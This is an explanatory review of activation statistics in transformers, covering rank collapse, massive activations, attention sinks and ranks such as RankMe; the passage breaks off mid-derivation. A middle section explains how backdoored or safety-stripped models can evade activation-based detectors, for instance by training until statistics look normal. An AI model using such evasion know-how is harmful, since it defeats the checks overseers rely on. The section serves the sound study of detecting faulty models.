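# Detecting pathological internal dynamics in trained networks from activation statistics

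## What activation statistics are and what they are asked to reveal

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the network's weights are fixed after training. An activation statistic is a summary of activations over many inputs, such as their largest value or the number of directions that the network's internal vectors occupy.

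Engineers collect these statistics because one very large activation can set the numerical scale for a whole low-precision computation and leave little resolution for ordinary values (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*). A more ambitious use is to diagnose the odd internal states that large networks sometimes fall into. A statistic that took little compute and exposed a fault before anyone tested the model's behaviour would help a laboratory in the middle of an expensive training run, or a user who has downloaded a model from a stranger. Whether any statistic does this reliably is an open question.

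### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The training loss measures how badly it does so. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the average loss per token is

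$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The loss curve plots the training loss against training steps. Engineers also compute a held-out loss, the same quantity on text kept out of training.

Inside the model each token starts as a vector of $d$ numbers, one per channel. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the design that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which is that of the widely used Llama models, neither block replaces the vector. The network adds the output of each block $\mathcal{F}_i$ to what was there before:

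$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i)).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on how transformers compute, describes every block as taking in a linear projection of the stream and adding another linear projection back. Since blocks only add to the stream, a large value that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

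RMSNorm, the normalisation step in the formula, rescales a vector to a standard length, preserving only its direction: $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{h}/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$. A single huge entry therefore shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector of 1,024 channels has one entry of 1,000 and the rest of size 1, normalisation reduces the large entry to about 32 and every other entry to about 0.03.

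Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads, and as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a head gathers information from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current one. It does this with three projections of each normalised token vector, the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query $\mathbf{q}_i$ of token $i$ with the key $\mathbf{k}_j$ of every token $j$ up to $i$ and turns the scores into attention weights,

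$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

then averages the values with those weights. The weights for one token always sum to 1, so a head has no way of giving attention to nothing. The feed-forward block works on each token separately: it projects the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

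A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Most developers publish only the final one, but the research group EleutherAI released 154 for each model in its Pythia family, spread over 143,000 training steps. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) ran text through many of these checkpoints to see how the largest activations grew.

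### The conditions at issue

In rank collapse, the representations of different tokens or inputs become nearly proportional or identical, so the network can no longer treat one token differently from another. Under certain assumptions, attention provably drives a network to this state.

Massive activations are activations in a few channels of a few tokens that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in two fixed channels, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In most models, a few early feed-forward blocks add these values and late blocks cancel them.

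An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, limits the term to tokens that contribute little despite the attention they receive, so an informative token with high attention is not a sink.

A loss spike is a sharp jump in training loss from which the run recovers. If the run does not recover, the event is a loss explosion. Both are visible in the loss curve, so an activation statistic is useful here only if it changes before the loss jumps or helps identify the cause.

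Representation collapse is a broad loss of variety in a network's representations during training. It includes cases where the network stops using some dimensions and cases where neurons stop responding to any input.

Not all of these conditions are pathological. Massive activations and attention sinks occur in most language models that work well, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that either can be suppressed on its own without harming language modelling. Finding one in a model is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A diagnosis has to rest on how far the model departs from what is normal for similar models.

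### Measures of size

For one layer and one input, let $h$ be the array of all activations in the residual stream. The two basic statistics are the maximum, $\max|h|$, and the max-to-median ratio,

$$r = \frac{\max|h|}{\mathrm{median}|h|}.$$

A common rule of thumb, from the 2024 paper that named massive activations, counts an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The rule suits large models, but in the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues saw the same sharp peaks in a few channels even though the ratio reached only 83 and the values stayed below 100. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the ratio reached 3,200. They dropped the thresholds and tracked the ratio instead.

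A higher maximum activation also doesn't always mean a higher ratio of maximum to median. Chen and colleagues found a peak of 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the median within that token's vector was 13.9, so the ratio was about 574 and the model failed the rule. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at only 1,512 but passed because its median was 0.578. These ratios are not directly comparable with those of Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, who took the median over all tokens in the layer rather than over a single token's vector.

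A maximum depends on one extreme value, so a single unusual text could produce it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues repeated their scan of four models on random subsamples of 1,000 and 2,000 texts from their corpus of 5,000. The peaks stayed at the same order of magnitude, with a standard deviation of at most about 10% of the mean.

### Measures of spread

The next group of statistics counts directions. Stack the vectors of $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, each of which measures how far the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

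$$\mathrm{erank}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The stable rank is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

$$\mathrm{srank}(H) = \frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the usual recipe: subtract the mean vector, compute the covariance, take its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and form

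$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

For data with a mean of zero, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values, so all three statistics can be computed from the same list of numbers. Each equals 1 when the data lie along one direction and $d$ when all $d$ directions carry equal weight.

In between, these measures differ. Stable rank depends mostly on how dominant the leading direction is, as *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) notes, and barely changes with how the remainder is distributed once that remainder is small. Effective rank accounts for the whole tail of weak directions. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it gives the tail less weight than an entropy does. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that the two can differ in size when the tail is heavy, though they often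 move together. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) makes the same distinction and tracks both the entropy of the eigenvalues and the participation ratio inside feed-forward blocks.

### A worked example

If a representation has four directions with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of those shares is 1.28, so the effective rank is $e^{1.28}$, or about 3.6. The squared singular values are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 30. The stable rank is therefore 30/16, or about 1.9, and the participation ratio is $30^2/(16^2 + 9^2 + 4^2 + 1^2) = 900/354$, or about 2.5. If the largest singular value were 100 instead of 4, the effective rank would fall to about 1.3, and the stable rank and participation ratio would both fall to about 1.0.

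| Statistic | Values 4, 3, 2, 1 | Values 100, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3.60 | 1.32 |
| Effective rank on squared values | 2.94 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio on squared values | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank | 1.88 | 1.00 |

The other three directions still carry what they carried before, but one outlier dominates the calculations. As a result, all of the figures in the last column suggest that the representation has shrunk to one direction.

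*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports an example of this from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a sound pretrained model with 1,024 channels. One direction held 99.5% of the variance, and the effective rank computed on covariance eigenvalues (the second row of the table) was 1.06 out of 1,024. On the same activations, RankMe, a widely used statistic that applies the entropy formula to the singular values themselves, gave 120. The covariance version was already almost at its minimum of 1, so it could not be used to detect collapse at that layer. When Wang first rescaled every token's vector to the same length, the covariance version rose to 309.

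Such mix-ups can happen even when two measures share a name. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) also uses the term stable rank, but computes it from squared covariance eigenvalues, $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/\lambda_1^2$. For singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, that formula gives 1.38, while the other definition gives 1.88. Subtracting the mean can also change the result. When Wang damaged runs with too high a learning rate, RankMe fell in all three repetitions with the mean removed, but rose in two of them without that step. A reported rank is hard to interpret unless its author also states the formula, the layer and the treatment of the mean.

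### Measures of attention

The attention entropy of token $i$ in one head is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_{j} A_{i,j}\ln A_{i,j}.$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and $\ln T$ (about 4.16 for 64 tokens) when the weight is spread evenly over $T$ tokens. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) averaged it over tokens, heads and examples and found that very low values accompany unstable training.

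Entropy collapse and rank collapse are nearly opposites, though they are easy to confuse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes rank collapse as meaning that "diverse token vectors cannot be achieved", while entropy collapse prevents tokens from mixing uniformly. Zhai and colleagues note that under entropy collapse the attention matrix keeps a high rank and gradients tend to grow large, whereas earlier theory links rank collapse to vanishing gradients. A monitor designed to detect one kind of collapse would therefore probably miss the other.

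Sinks call for a different count. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, computed the average share of attention that the first token receives in a head,

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1},$$

and counted the head as a sink head if $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.3. Their statistic for a whole model is the percentage of such heads. They admit that no principle fixes the threshold, and they hold the text length constant because longer texts lower the score. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) skips the threshold and reports the mean share directly. The choice has consequences: a model whose heads all give the first token 0.29 scores 0% on the thresholded count, and a model with half its heads at 0.55 and half at 0.05 scores 50%, although the mean shares are almost equal.

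The share of sink heads also depends on the input. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads were sink heads on natural text, but the figure dropped to zero when Gu and colleagues fed the model a single repeated token.

### Unhealthy and untrustworthy models

People hope to detect two kinds of fault from a model's activations. A model is unhealthy if it is unstable or performs worse than it should given its training. It is untrustworthy if someone has given it a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger), if its safety training has been stripped out, or if fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples has made it broadly harmful. A test that finds no sign of one kind of fault does not necessarily rule out the other.

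Activation statistics can miss harmful behaviour. A backdoored model may perform very well when its trigger is absent, since the attacker needs people to use it. Ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger, so a statistic averaged over them may show no trace of the behaviour it unlocks. Spread statistics such as effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio depend only on singular values, which stay the same when all the vectors in a representation are rotated together. They therefore measure how many directions are in use, but not which ones. Fine-tuning could weaken a direction that leads to refusals and strengthen another of equal size that leads to compliance without changing any of these statistics.

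A model's behaviour can change a great deal while a health statistic barely moves. Chat tuning changes how a model responds to almost any request, yet when Gu and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions, the percentage of sink heads moved by less than one point in three of them. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, it went from 99.02% to 98.85%. The exception was Mistral-7B, where it fell from 97.49% to 88.34%. Chat tuning is not an attack, and results for one statistic on four models cannot settle how a backdoor would affect other statistics or models.

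A network can also be clearly unhealthy, as it is in the middle of a loss spike, without giving any reason to distrust it. To find untrustworthy models, a detector probably has to look at particular directions or inputs, or compare the model being tested with a reference model that is assumed to be sound.

### What a useful flag must do

A flag is a rule that raises an alarm when a statistic crosses a threshold. It should fire early enough for someone to act, and it should work on models other than the one used to set its threshold. The second requirement is hard to meet because statistics can vary widely between models. Chen and colleagues found peaks that differ by almost four orders of magnitude among models of similar size. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the activations of larger models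 have a lower effective rank relative to their width. A fixed threshold on either statistic would sort models by family or size and might not help detect faults.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. If one fine-tuned model in a thousand has a backdoor, a flag that catches every backdoored model and fires on only 1% of sound ones would raise about eleven alarms per thousand models, ten of them false.

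Finally, the flag has to add information beyond what easier methods provide. During training, the obvious alternative is the loss, which for a language model needs no labels because the next token supplies the answer. For a finished model, the alternative is a short behavioural test. A few dozen prompts will usually reveal missing safety training, so a statistic adds little there beyond speed. A working statistic would be most useful for detecting a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which the same test would miss.

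Wang tested an alarm against most of these requirements. Each of three runs of Qwen3-0.6B trained normally for 300 steps and then split into four branches. One continued as before, one had its learning rate raised fifteenfold, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one moved to mathematics problems at a raised learning rate. Any of five statistics could trigger the alarm by rising or falling too far. Wang set the thresholds on the healthy branches of two runs and tested them on the third, rotating so that each run served once as the test.

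The alarm went off within 60 steps in all nine damaged branches, but it came before the held-out loss showed a problem in only one, and then by a single ten-step measurement. It also went off in all three healthy branches, because healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within any one of them. In a separate set of longer runs, repeating eight examples raised the held-out loss to 75% above that of a healthy run. RankMe rose too, so anyone who took a fall in rank as the sign of damage would have judged the worst model to be the best. These results come from one small model and two calibration runs per test, which are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. The experiment is still a strong standard for testing other flags.

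### The kinds of evidence

Few studies test a flag in this way. Most of the evidence comes from work with other aims, and the conclusions it can support depend on each study's design.

A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but only those. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, proved that the lowest possible attention entropy falls exponentially as the attention scores grow. This shows how far entropy can fall, but not how often it falls that far. Studies that dissect trained models, such as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace a phenomenon to particular blocks and then alter the design to see whether it disappears. They are the best source on mechanism, but finding a mechanism in sound models doesn't show how often faulty ones would be detected.

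Surveys of released models establish what is normal. Chen and colleagues covered 27 checkpoints from eight families, but those families differ in size, data and architecture all at once, so such a survey can seldom show why two families' statistics differ. Records of large training runs capture real failures at real scale, but each run happens only once. If a statistic climbed before a loss spike, nobody can repeat the run without the climb to see whether the spike still occurs.

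Experimenters who induce a failure know its cause and the exact step at which it began, so they can measure warning time. Wang's branches are an example, though a failure induced in a small network may not resemble one that arises unprompted in a large one. Controlled comparisons vary one training choice at a time. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* and found that effective rank varied with choices such as batch size and weight decay, while the ordinary loss better predicted performance on unfamiliar text. They mainly studied the effective rank of the weight matrix that turns the final representation into token scores, but the last layer's activations did not reliably predict performance either.

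To study trustworthiness, researchers mainly use planted-fault models, which they give a known defect so that they can count how often a detector finds it and how often it wrongly flags a model without one. The results may not hold for other kinds of defect, and an attacker who knows how the detector works can choose one of those or train the model until the statistic looks normal.

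## What has been proved about rank collapse

Rank collapse has the most developed theory of the conditions described so far. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that in a network built only from attention layers, all tokens converge extremely fast towards the same vector. Most later proofs concern how the other parts of a real transformer change this result.

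### The 2021 theorem

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of the tokens in a text. The residual is what remains after subtracting from every row the single vector $\mathbf{x}$ that fits them all best:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{x}^\top.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{x}^\top$ repeats $\mathbf{x}$ in every row. If size is measured by the sum of squares, $\mathbf{x}$ is the mean row. A residual of zero means all the tokens are identical. This residual is unrelated to the residual stream.

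The theorem covers a network of $L$ attention layers with $H$ heads each. The network has no feed-forward blocks and no skip connections, the additions that carry a block's input past it and so create the residual stream. Write $r_l$ for the size of the residual after $l$ layers, measured as $\lVert\mathrm{res}(X^l)\rVert_{1,\infty}$. Then

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L},\qquad c=\frac{4H\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}},$$

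where $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $\beta$ is a cap on the weights. Every head in every layer must satisfy $\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_1\lVert W_h\rVert_{1,\infty}\le\beta$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key projections and $W_h$ combines the value and output projections. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the largest sum of absolute values down any column, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{1,\infty}$ is the geometric mean of that and the largest sum along any row.

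One layer therefore turns a residual of size $r$ into one of at most $cr^3$. With $c=1$ and a start of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 7 in a billion after three. Halving at each layer would leave 0.0625 after three. The decay is doubly exponential because the exponent, $3^L$, grows exponentially with the depth $L$.

But cubing shrinks only numbers below 1. Starting from 2, the same rule gives 8 and then 512, so the bound is no longer useful. In general, the bound shrinks only if $cr^2<1$. Dong and colleagues state the guarantee for inputs with a small residual in networks where $4\beta H<\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. For a network the size of BERT, an early language model with 12 heads, query vectors of length 64 and 768 channels, this requires $\beta$ below 1/6. Yet if the entries of both combined matrices averaged 0.01 in absolute value, $\beta$ would have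 to be at least 59. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse far outside it in experiments.

### Why averaging pulls tokens together

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head's output for each token is a weighted average of the same set of value vectors. These averages lie closer together than the value vectors themselves. If the weights stayed fixed from layer to layer, the spread would shrink exponentially, by a roughly constant factor per layer. The cubic rate arises because the weights also depend on the tokens.

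To see this, write $X=\mathbf{1}\mathbf{x}^\top+R$, where $R$ is the residual, and multiply out the attention scores $XW_{QK}X^\top$. Two of the four resulting terms add the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax ignores them. The remaining scores are

$$\mathbf{1}\,\mathbf{x}^\top W_{QK}R^\top + R\,W_{QK}R^\top.$$

The first term has identical rows, so on its own it would make every token attend in the same way. All tokens would then receive the same average, and collapse would be complete in one step. Only $RW_{QK}R^\top$ lets tokens attend differently, and it contains $R$ twice. If the tokens move ten times closer together, the differences in how they attend become about a hundred times smaller. Those differences then multiply $R$ itself, which adds a third factor of $R$.

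A small example of the process has two tokens, each a single number, $r$ and $-r$. With all weights equal to 1, each token's scores are $r^2$ for itself and $-r^2$ for the other. The new values are $\pm r\tanh(r^2)$, which is close to $\pm r^3$ when $r$ is small. Tokens that start at $\pm0.5$ move to $\pm0.122$, then $\pm0.0018$, then about $\pm6\times10^{-9}$.

The proof requires every token to be able to attend to every other one, so it doesn't cover GPT-style models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves collapse for any attention pattern in which at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries, as the first token can in GPT-style models. The result assumes that each token can attend to itself, and that the query and key weights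 and the product of the value matrices stay bounded. The guaranteed rate is only singly exponential. It is slower when tokens attend only to their neighbours. It is also slower when attention is concentrated rather than even, which fits the view that attention sinks slow the mixing of tokens.

### Skip connections and feed-forward blocks

Skip connections let information bypass each attention layer. Dong and colleagues wrote the output of a network as a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head in a layer or bypasses the layer. Without skips, all $H^L$ paths have the full length $L$, and each one collapses so fast that the output collapses too, however many paths there are. With skips, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths pass through only $l$ layers, and one path leaves the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues then isolated paths in small six-layer transformers trained on three tasks to see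 which ones mattered. Paths through a single layer reached accuracies above 0.8 at memorising labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding convex hulls, while long paths did little better than guessing.

The paper's result about skip connections is much weaker. It proves that some choices of weights keep the residual from shrinking, but its example sets all the value weights to zero, so attention does nothing. It leaves a tight lower bound as an open problem.

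Feed-forward blocks can magnify the differences between tokens. In the bound, $c$ is multiplied by the largest factor by which a block can do this. A large factor weakens the bound, but the decay remains doubly exponential. Because these blocks process each token independently, they cannot separate two identical tokens.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that token vectors can still converge to the same direction when skip connections are present. The proof assumes random initial weights, uniform attention across all tokens, linear feed-forward blocks, input token vectors of equal length and no normalisation. If blocks and skips carry equal weight, the average correlation between tokens tends to 1 as depth grows. Their formulas imply that in a long text with an initial correlation of 0.1, it reaches about 0.78 after five layers and 0.99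 after ten.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that skip connections preserve the residual. In the model of Noci and colleagues, the expected squared size of the residual doubles at every layer, but the expected squared size of the part that all tokens share quadruples, so the differences between tokens become negligible in proportion. A monitor that tracked only the absolute size of the residual would not detect this collapse. Multiplying each block's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$ prevents it, and in the same example holds the correlation at about 0.23 however deep the network is.

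### Vanishing gradients

Collapse also makes a network harder to train. When all tokens in a layer are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the attention weights doesn't affect the loss, and there is no gradient for improving them. Noci and colleagues proved that, with uniform attention and exactly identical tokens, the expected gradients of the query and key weights are zero.

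The analysis of partial collapse also assumes that tokens are Gaussian and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The squared gradient of the attention output is then proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$ for the query weights and to $1+\rho(n-1)$ for the value weights, where $n$ is the number of tokens. At a correlation of 0.9, the squared query gradient is 1% of what it would be for uncorrelated tokens, while the value gradient is larger. The ratio between the two might therefore be a useful warning sign during training, although computing it requires gradients as well as activations.

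There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Noci and colleagues trained a small German-to-English translation model with plain gradient descent and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The standard design scored 31.36. Scaling the blocks' outputs and removing normalisation raised the score to 32.79. Also adjusting the sharpness of attention raised it to 35.69, slightly above the 35.39 that the standard design reached with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. Most of the gain came from the change to attention, so the experiment supports their account of gradients more than it supports the claim that collapse itself does harm.

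### Collapse in width

All of these results concern depth. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) described a form of collapse that needs only one layer and worsens as the text gets longer. It assumed random weights, no causal mask, and mutually orthogonal input tokens of equal norm, which requires at least as many channels as tokens.

With random weights, a head does not systematically favor any token, so its attention matrix for a text of $T$ tokens is a uniform matrix, with $1/T$ in every cell, plus noise. As $T$ grows, the largest singular value tends to 1, while the second is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the query and key weights. In a long enough text, nearly everything a token receives is therefore the average over the whole text, which is the same for every token.

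Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the stable rank of $XX^\top$, which is never higher than that of $X$ itself, then tends to 1. Subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight makes the stable rank grow in proportion to the text length instead.

They also saw width collapse when they broke some of their assumptions, by using ordinary sentences as input and by running TinyBERT, a small model with 312 channels, on texts of more than 312 tokens. But all of these networks were untrained. The argument depends on attention heads not favoring particular tokens, and training makes them favor some strongly.

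### The dispute over layer normalisation

Layer normalisation predates RMSNorm and differs from it by also subtracting the mean of each token's vector. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation "plays no role" in preventing collapse. They treated it as a rescaling of channels, which multiplies the token matrix from the right and so cannot raise its rank. In a transformer, however, normalisation rescales each token by its own factor.

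Wu and colleagues proved that layer normalization can change whether tokens collapse. They kept only its rescaling step, which is equivalent to RMSNorm. Tokens still collapse exponentially if the value matrices are orthogonal (so that they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them), every token can influence every other, and the input has full rank with no more tokens than channels. With other value matrices, the tokens may not collapse.

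Their counterexample has two tokens with two channels each. The first token attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both, and the value matrix is

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & w\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w>1.$$

Suppose $w=2$ and the first token has settled at $(0,1)$. If the second token is at $(-0.5,-0.866)$, averaging the two and multiplying by $W_V$ gives $(-0.25,-0.433)$, which is the second token at half its length. Normalisation restores the length, which returns the token to where it started. Without normalisation, the second token would keep moving toward the first, and the two would merge.

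For GPT-style attention, Wu and colleagues proved that some weights allow equilibria (states that a further layer leaves unchanged) of every possible rank, and that a set of inputs with non-zero volume avoids collapse. They chose these weights themselves, and training may not find similar ones. They also did not prove that tokens settle into any particular equilibrium. In simulations, the equilibria were stable only in certain directions, and a fairly small range of starting points led to each.

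Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues instead that layer normalisation is exactly neutral. His theorem states that it preserves the affine rank of the tokens, the number of dimensions needed to contain them as a cloud of points. The theorem assumes that no token has the same value in every channel, no learned scale is zero, the all-ones vector is not a combination of the tokens, and the list of token standard deviations is not a combination of the columns of the mean-subtracted matrix.

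Cirrincione describes these conditions as mild, but a matrix of full rank always violates one of the last two. If there are at least as many tokens as channels, the all-ones vector is a combination of the tokens. If there are fewer tokens than channels, any list of standard deviations is a combination of the columns. The loss is small in practice, because subtracting the mean in a long text removes one direction out of hundreds.

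Cirrincione's theorem describes how a single normalisation step affects exact rank, while Wu and colleagues' result describes where the tokens end up after many layers. Exact rank counts two vectors as two directions even when the angle between them is a millionth of a degree, so it can stay constant at every layer while the tokens converge. Wu and colleagues' result therefore matters more to anyone worried about collapse, and it shows that normalisation can prevent collapse but is not guaranteed to.

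### A floor under attention entropy

Entropy collapse, in which attention narrows to very few tokens, has a bound of its own. Zhai and colleagues proved in 2023 that attention entropy cannot fall below a floor set by the size of the weights and inputs. Let $s$ be the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix times that of $XX^\top$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and let $g=s\sqrt{T/(T-1)}$. Then for every token

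$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i)\ \ge\ \ln\!\big(1+(T-1)e^{-g}\big)+\frac{(T-1)\,g\,e^{-g}}{1+(T-1)e^{-g}}.$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when one score exceeds all the others by $g$, the widest gap that $s$ allows. For 64 tokens, this lower bound is 4.16 at $s=0$, 1.8 at $s=5$, 0.03 at $s=10$ and about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at $s=20$.

This holds for any softmax attention layer, trained or not. Very low entropy requires large scores, but large scores do not guarantee it. Since normalisation fixes the length of the token vectors, a continuing rise in $s$ on texts of a given length points to growing query and key weights.

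The floor is a poor alarm threshold because ordinary weights already bring it close to zero. With 768 channels, heads of size 64 and normalised tokens, a query-key matrix whose largest singular value is only 0.1 lowers the floor for 64 tokens to about 0.04 or less. Small query and key weights make all tokens attend alike, which favours rank collapse, while large ones make entropy collapse possible.

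### What trained networks look like

Dong and colleagues tested their theorem on three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the residual at every layer as a share of the layer's output. With the skip connections removed, all three models collapsed rapidly, both before and after training, but the intact models did not. Feed-forward blocks seemed to give no protection against collapse. However, removing the skips from a trained model gives those blocks inputs unlike the ones they were trained on, so the test probably understates their effect.

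Wu and colleagues ran intact BERT, ALBERT, GPT-2 and T5 models on 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. All four kept full rank through every layer, with the smallest singular value well above zero. But the cosine similarity between tokens (1 for vectors that point the same way) rose with depth as the tokens crowded into a narrow region.

That crowding can be extreme in models that work. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports that in a trained GPT-2 Medium and a trained vision transformer, the most common similarity between tokens was 1.0 in every layer examined. Replacing the attention mechanism with one that carries scores from layer to layer removed the peak at 1.0 and improved GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 20.85 to 19.61. But the replacement changed more than token similarity, so the improvement does not show that the crowding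 was harmful.

In *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, Kalvakolanu (2026) measured an effective rank of 4.21 at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 channels, and 3.16 at the same layer in another test. Both measurements used a handful of sentences.

The same experiments show that results from untrained networks do not always hold in trained ones. Kalvakolanu reduced the attention matrices to an eighth of their rank. This raised the final layer's effective rank from 17.45 to 39.94 in a small random network, but lowered layer 8's effective rank from 4.21 to 3.55 in the pretrained GPT-2.

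Exact rank is therefore nearly useless for monitoring, because it stays full while tokens converge. Average cosine similarity and the relative residual are better candidates. The two measures are equivalent if all token vectors have the same length; in a long text, a similarity of 0.99 then corresponds to a relative residual of 0.1. Neither has a natural alarm threshold, because sound models already show high similarity and no theorem gives the value at which a trained model's performance starts to degrade. Experiments that induce collapse during training are a better guide to that value. The proofs apply most directly before training, when a single pass through a new design with random weights would show whether its token vectors become aligned.

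In trained models, the choice between the two statistics also matters because token lengths can differ greatly. Suppose 127 of 128 tokens are identical vectors of length 1, and the last is perpendicular to them and has length 1,000. The relative residual, computed with sums of squares, is 0.996, which looks healthy, but the average cosine similarity is 0.98. A token with massive activations can have this effect, so a monitor should first rescale all tokens to the same length, as Wang did before computing effective rank.

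## How massive activations and attention sinks arise in trained models

Trained language models normally produce token vectors of very unequal length, which can mislead a measure of collapse. Researchers noticed the effect of these vectors on attention first. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues tried to run models efficiently on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that the method worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory, when perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens fixed the problem, although those tokens carry almost no meaning. Xiao and colleagues named the pattern the attention sink. A year later Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations and connected them to the same tokens.

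### The life of a spike

In 2026, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. They call the affected tokens and channels "spike tokens" and "spike channels".

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Before block 4, the first token's vector is about as large as any other. Block 4, a feed-forward block, adds enormous values to it in the spike channels. The next few dozen blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those channels, so the residual stream carries the spike almost unchanged through the middle of the network. Block 62 then adds values about the same size as block 4's but with the opposite sign, and the vector returns to a normal size. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds the spike and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it. Recording activations only at the last layer would therefore miss the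 spike in both models.

The early block can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of its input. If $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the normalised token vector, the block computes

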